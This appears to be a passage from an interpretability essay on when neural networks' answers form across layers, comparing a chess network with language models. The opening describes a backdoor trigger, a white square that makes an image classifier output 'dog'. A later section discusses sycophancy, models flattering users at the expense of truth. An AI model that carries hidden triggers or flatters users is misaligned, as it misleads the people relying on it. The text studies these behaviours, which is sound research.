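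The most striking late reversal came from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a network during training. A small white square in the corner of almost any image made the network classify it as a dog. Accuracy on images with the square was still 87% at the fourth small classifier, then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output.

The white square is as simple a feature as the white patch on the Japanese characters, yet the patch determined answers at layer 1, while the square did so only near the end. One likely reason is that the backdoored network also had to classify ordinary images, so it needed its usual features as well as the trigger. The method of reading the layers may also have contributed. If the small classifiers were trained only on images without the square, their training would not have taught them to respond to it, even if an early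 layer had already detected it. Either way, the late answer depends on a surface feature and involves no calculation.

### Early words in language models

Early layers in language models tend to favour common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applies the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens, to text from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third at the output. The final layers had replaced almost 80% of these common early candidates and nearly all early candidates outside the hundred most common tokens.

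In the study, Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how little context an early layer has. Without any information about a sentence, a model's best guess would be a word like "the". Leela's early preference for captures looks similar, because captures and common words are both guesses that need little information and often turn out to be wrong. But in ordinary text a common word is often the right answer. When the final prediction was a word such as "the" or "a", it first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

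These early words may reflect how the tuned lens was trained rather than guesses by the model. Training fits the lens to the model's final predictions, so when a layer's vector carries little information, the lens does best by predicting the most frequent words. The researchers checked for bias by making the word "the" count a thousand times less during the lens's training, but it was still the second most common early reading. This makes it unlikely that the word's frequency in the lens's training caused the result, but it doesn't show that the model itself first favours "the" and later switches to another word.

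A test with fixed options relies less on the lens. In lens readings for multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D first rise to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and then the top-ranked letter switches among them. To test whether these are separate stages, Gupta and colleagues copied vectors from a prompt about whether a film review was positive or negative into a prompt with a multiple-choice question. When they copied vectors from an early layer, Pythia still answered with one of the four letters. When they used a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

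The network fixes the type of answer before the answer itself, which resembles LCB's early shortlist of plausible squares. Fixing the type requires only the form of the question. In the film-review task, "positive" had the highest average rank until almost the last layer, which looks more like a default than a judgment about each review.

The order in which candidates settle is less informative, since they tend to settle by rank even in an untrained network. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured this tendency with a version of Kendall's *τ* that counts ties as disagreements and equals 1 when the order is perfect. The score averaged 0.19 in the trained model and 0.08 in the untrained one, so training strengthens the tendency, but it remains weak.

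They also checked how often the model's second choice was right when its first was wrong. The second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it was still changing until the last layer. Early settling again goes with accuracy, as it does for images. Easier sentences might explain both, since a predictable sentence would make the second choice settle sooner and be right more often.

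### Whether harder problems take more layers

If late answers come from longer calculations, harder problems should take more layers. Gupta and colleagues report some support for this from factual questions. When the answer was a single token, it first ranked top at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, another open model. When the answer had several tokens, the first token did not rank top until about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers, such as "New York City", the tokens first ranked top at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively, in Pythia.

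The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already written the earlier ones. After "New York", few words other than "City" are plausible, just as a starting square in LCB leaves few destinations. The first token may appear late because the model is planning the whole name, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, or just because there are more possible beginnings. Answers with several tokens took longer to appear than answers with one only when the model recalled the fact correctly.

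Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested the link between difficulty and depth more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and found no sign of it. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama models and measured how much this changed what later layers computed. They used these effects to calculate a depth score, the average layer weighted by importance, much like Litman's causal centre of mass for Maia-3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

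Csordás and colleagues then tested how long a model relied on each token in individual problems by replacing the token's vector with an uninformative average at successive layers. If a model adds 5, 7 and 3 in order, it needs the 3 only after it has added the first two numbers, so the 3 should matter until a later layer. In their arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps didn't use deeper layers. The result for a question that combined two facts was less clear.

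Gupta and colleagues measure when the final word becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measure which layers influence the computation. A word like "the" can be the top prediction from layer 5 onward even if the remaining layers influence the computation as much as they would for a rare noun. In that case, the early reading shows that the word was easy to predict, but not that the model stopped processing it.

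Csordás and colleagues used only ten mathematics problems for most of their measurements, so they could have missed rare calculations. Language models can also spread a long problem over many words instead of many layers, because each word they write becomes input for the next pass through the network. Leela has to choose its move in one pass, so it benefits more from fitting steps that depend on each other into its layers.

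The second half of a language model seems to work differently from the last layers of Leela. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half matter for the current word but depend little on one another, and skipping them has almost no effect on later words. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the probabilities. In Leela, at least some of the late layers' work builds on intermediate results, as the look-ahead head in layer 12 shows. On longer problems, the chess results are more similar to the language-model results, since raising Maia-3's rating shifted Litman's centre of mass about as much for checkmates in one move as for checkmates in three.

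Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model with an independently trained deeper one. They fitted linear maps that predict the deeper model's vectors from the shallow model's and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle layer of one corresponds roughly to the middle layer of the other. A deeper model may therefore do similar computation in smaller steps, and an answer at layer 20 doesn't necessarily take more computation than an answer at layer 10 of a network half as deep.

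### Misleading examples and agreement with the user

Later layers can also make a language model's answer worse when the prompt contains incorrect examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models some prompts with correctly solved examples and others with incorrectly solved ones. Both kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy kept falling for the prompts with incorrect examples.

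Part of the cause seems to be a set of attention heads in late layers, which Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads. These heads attend to the earlier examples and copy the false information from them. When the researchers ablated the heads, the late decline became smaller, so the heads contribute to the error.

Copying a label from an earlier example is a simple rule, yet here it acts in the late layers and replaces a better answer. Like the backdoor, this contradicts the idea that late answers come from calculation. As in Leela's forgotten puzzles, the correct answer leads at a middle layer and is then replaced, but Leela's late layers shift towards safer moves, while the language models follow a pattern in the prompt. Following the pattern might even be what the user wants. If every example labels a cheerful review "negative", the user may have reversed the labels on purpose.

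Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth, could involve a similar reversal. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) investigates how it arises in language models. The prompts include statements about a user's level of expertise in matched first-person and third-person versions, such as one in which the speaker is a beginner in psychology and one in which someone else is. Researchers can use these pairs to look for the layer at which switching between first and third person begins to affect the answer.

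The readings would be evidence that a model overrides the truth in a late layer only if the correct answer led at first and the user's view overtook it later. If the user's view led from the earliest layers, the model would have reached the same sycophantic answer without a reversal. This distinction is harder to apply to matters of opinion, which have no correct answer.

Results from one model may not apply to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on questions of fact with agreement on questions of opinion. Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does. The layer at which one model starts to agree with false claims is therefore a poor guide to the layer at which another model starts to agree with opinions.

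### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by calculating in a series of steps, as schoolchildren learn to do. Its evidence includes neurons, the units inside feed-forward sublayers, that each respond to certain numbers and raise the scores of certain answers.

One of these neurons is in layer 30, whereas Leela has only 15 layers. The paper classifies it under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and another for results matching the written pattern 005. The number tokens it supports most strongly include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891. The neuron would give a poor answer by itself, so the model has to combine it with others that favour the correct number but not the same wrong ones.

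Rough rules can combine to give an exact result. To add 37 and 48, one rule could use the first digits to favour results between 70 and 89. Another could use the last digits to favour results ending in 5, which leaves 75 and 85. A third could favour the 80s because both last digits are large. Only 85 fits all three rules. No rule depends on another's result, so a network could apply all three in the same layer. By contrast, a pupil using the method taught at school has to add the last digits before knowing whether to carry a one.

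A neuron that acts in layer 30 therefore doesn't have to be the last step of a long calculation. It may act late because information about the two numbers has to reach the right token first, or because training happened to put the rule there. One example also can't show where the whole answer forms, since other neurons may contribute earlier.

Ablation wouldn't distinguish a neuron that favours results in the 80s from one that holds a true intermediate result, because removing either would lower the score of 85. To tell them apart, a researcher could change the intermediate result and see whether the rest of the calculation changes accordingly. If the model adds the last digits first, replacing their sum of 15 with 5 should also remove the carry and change the answer from 85 to 75.
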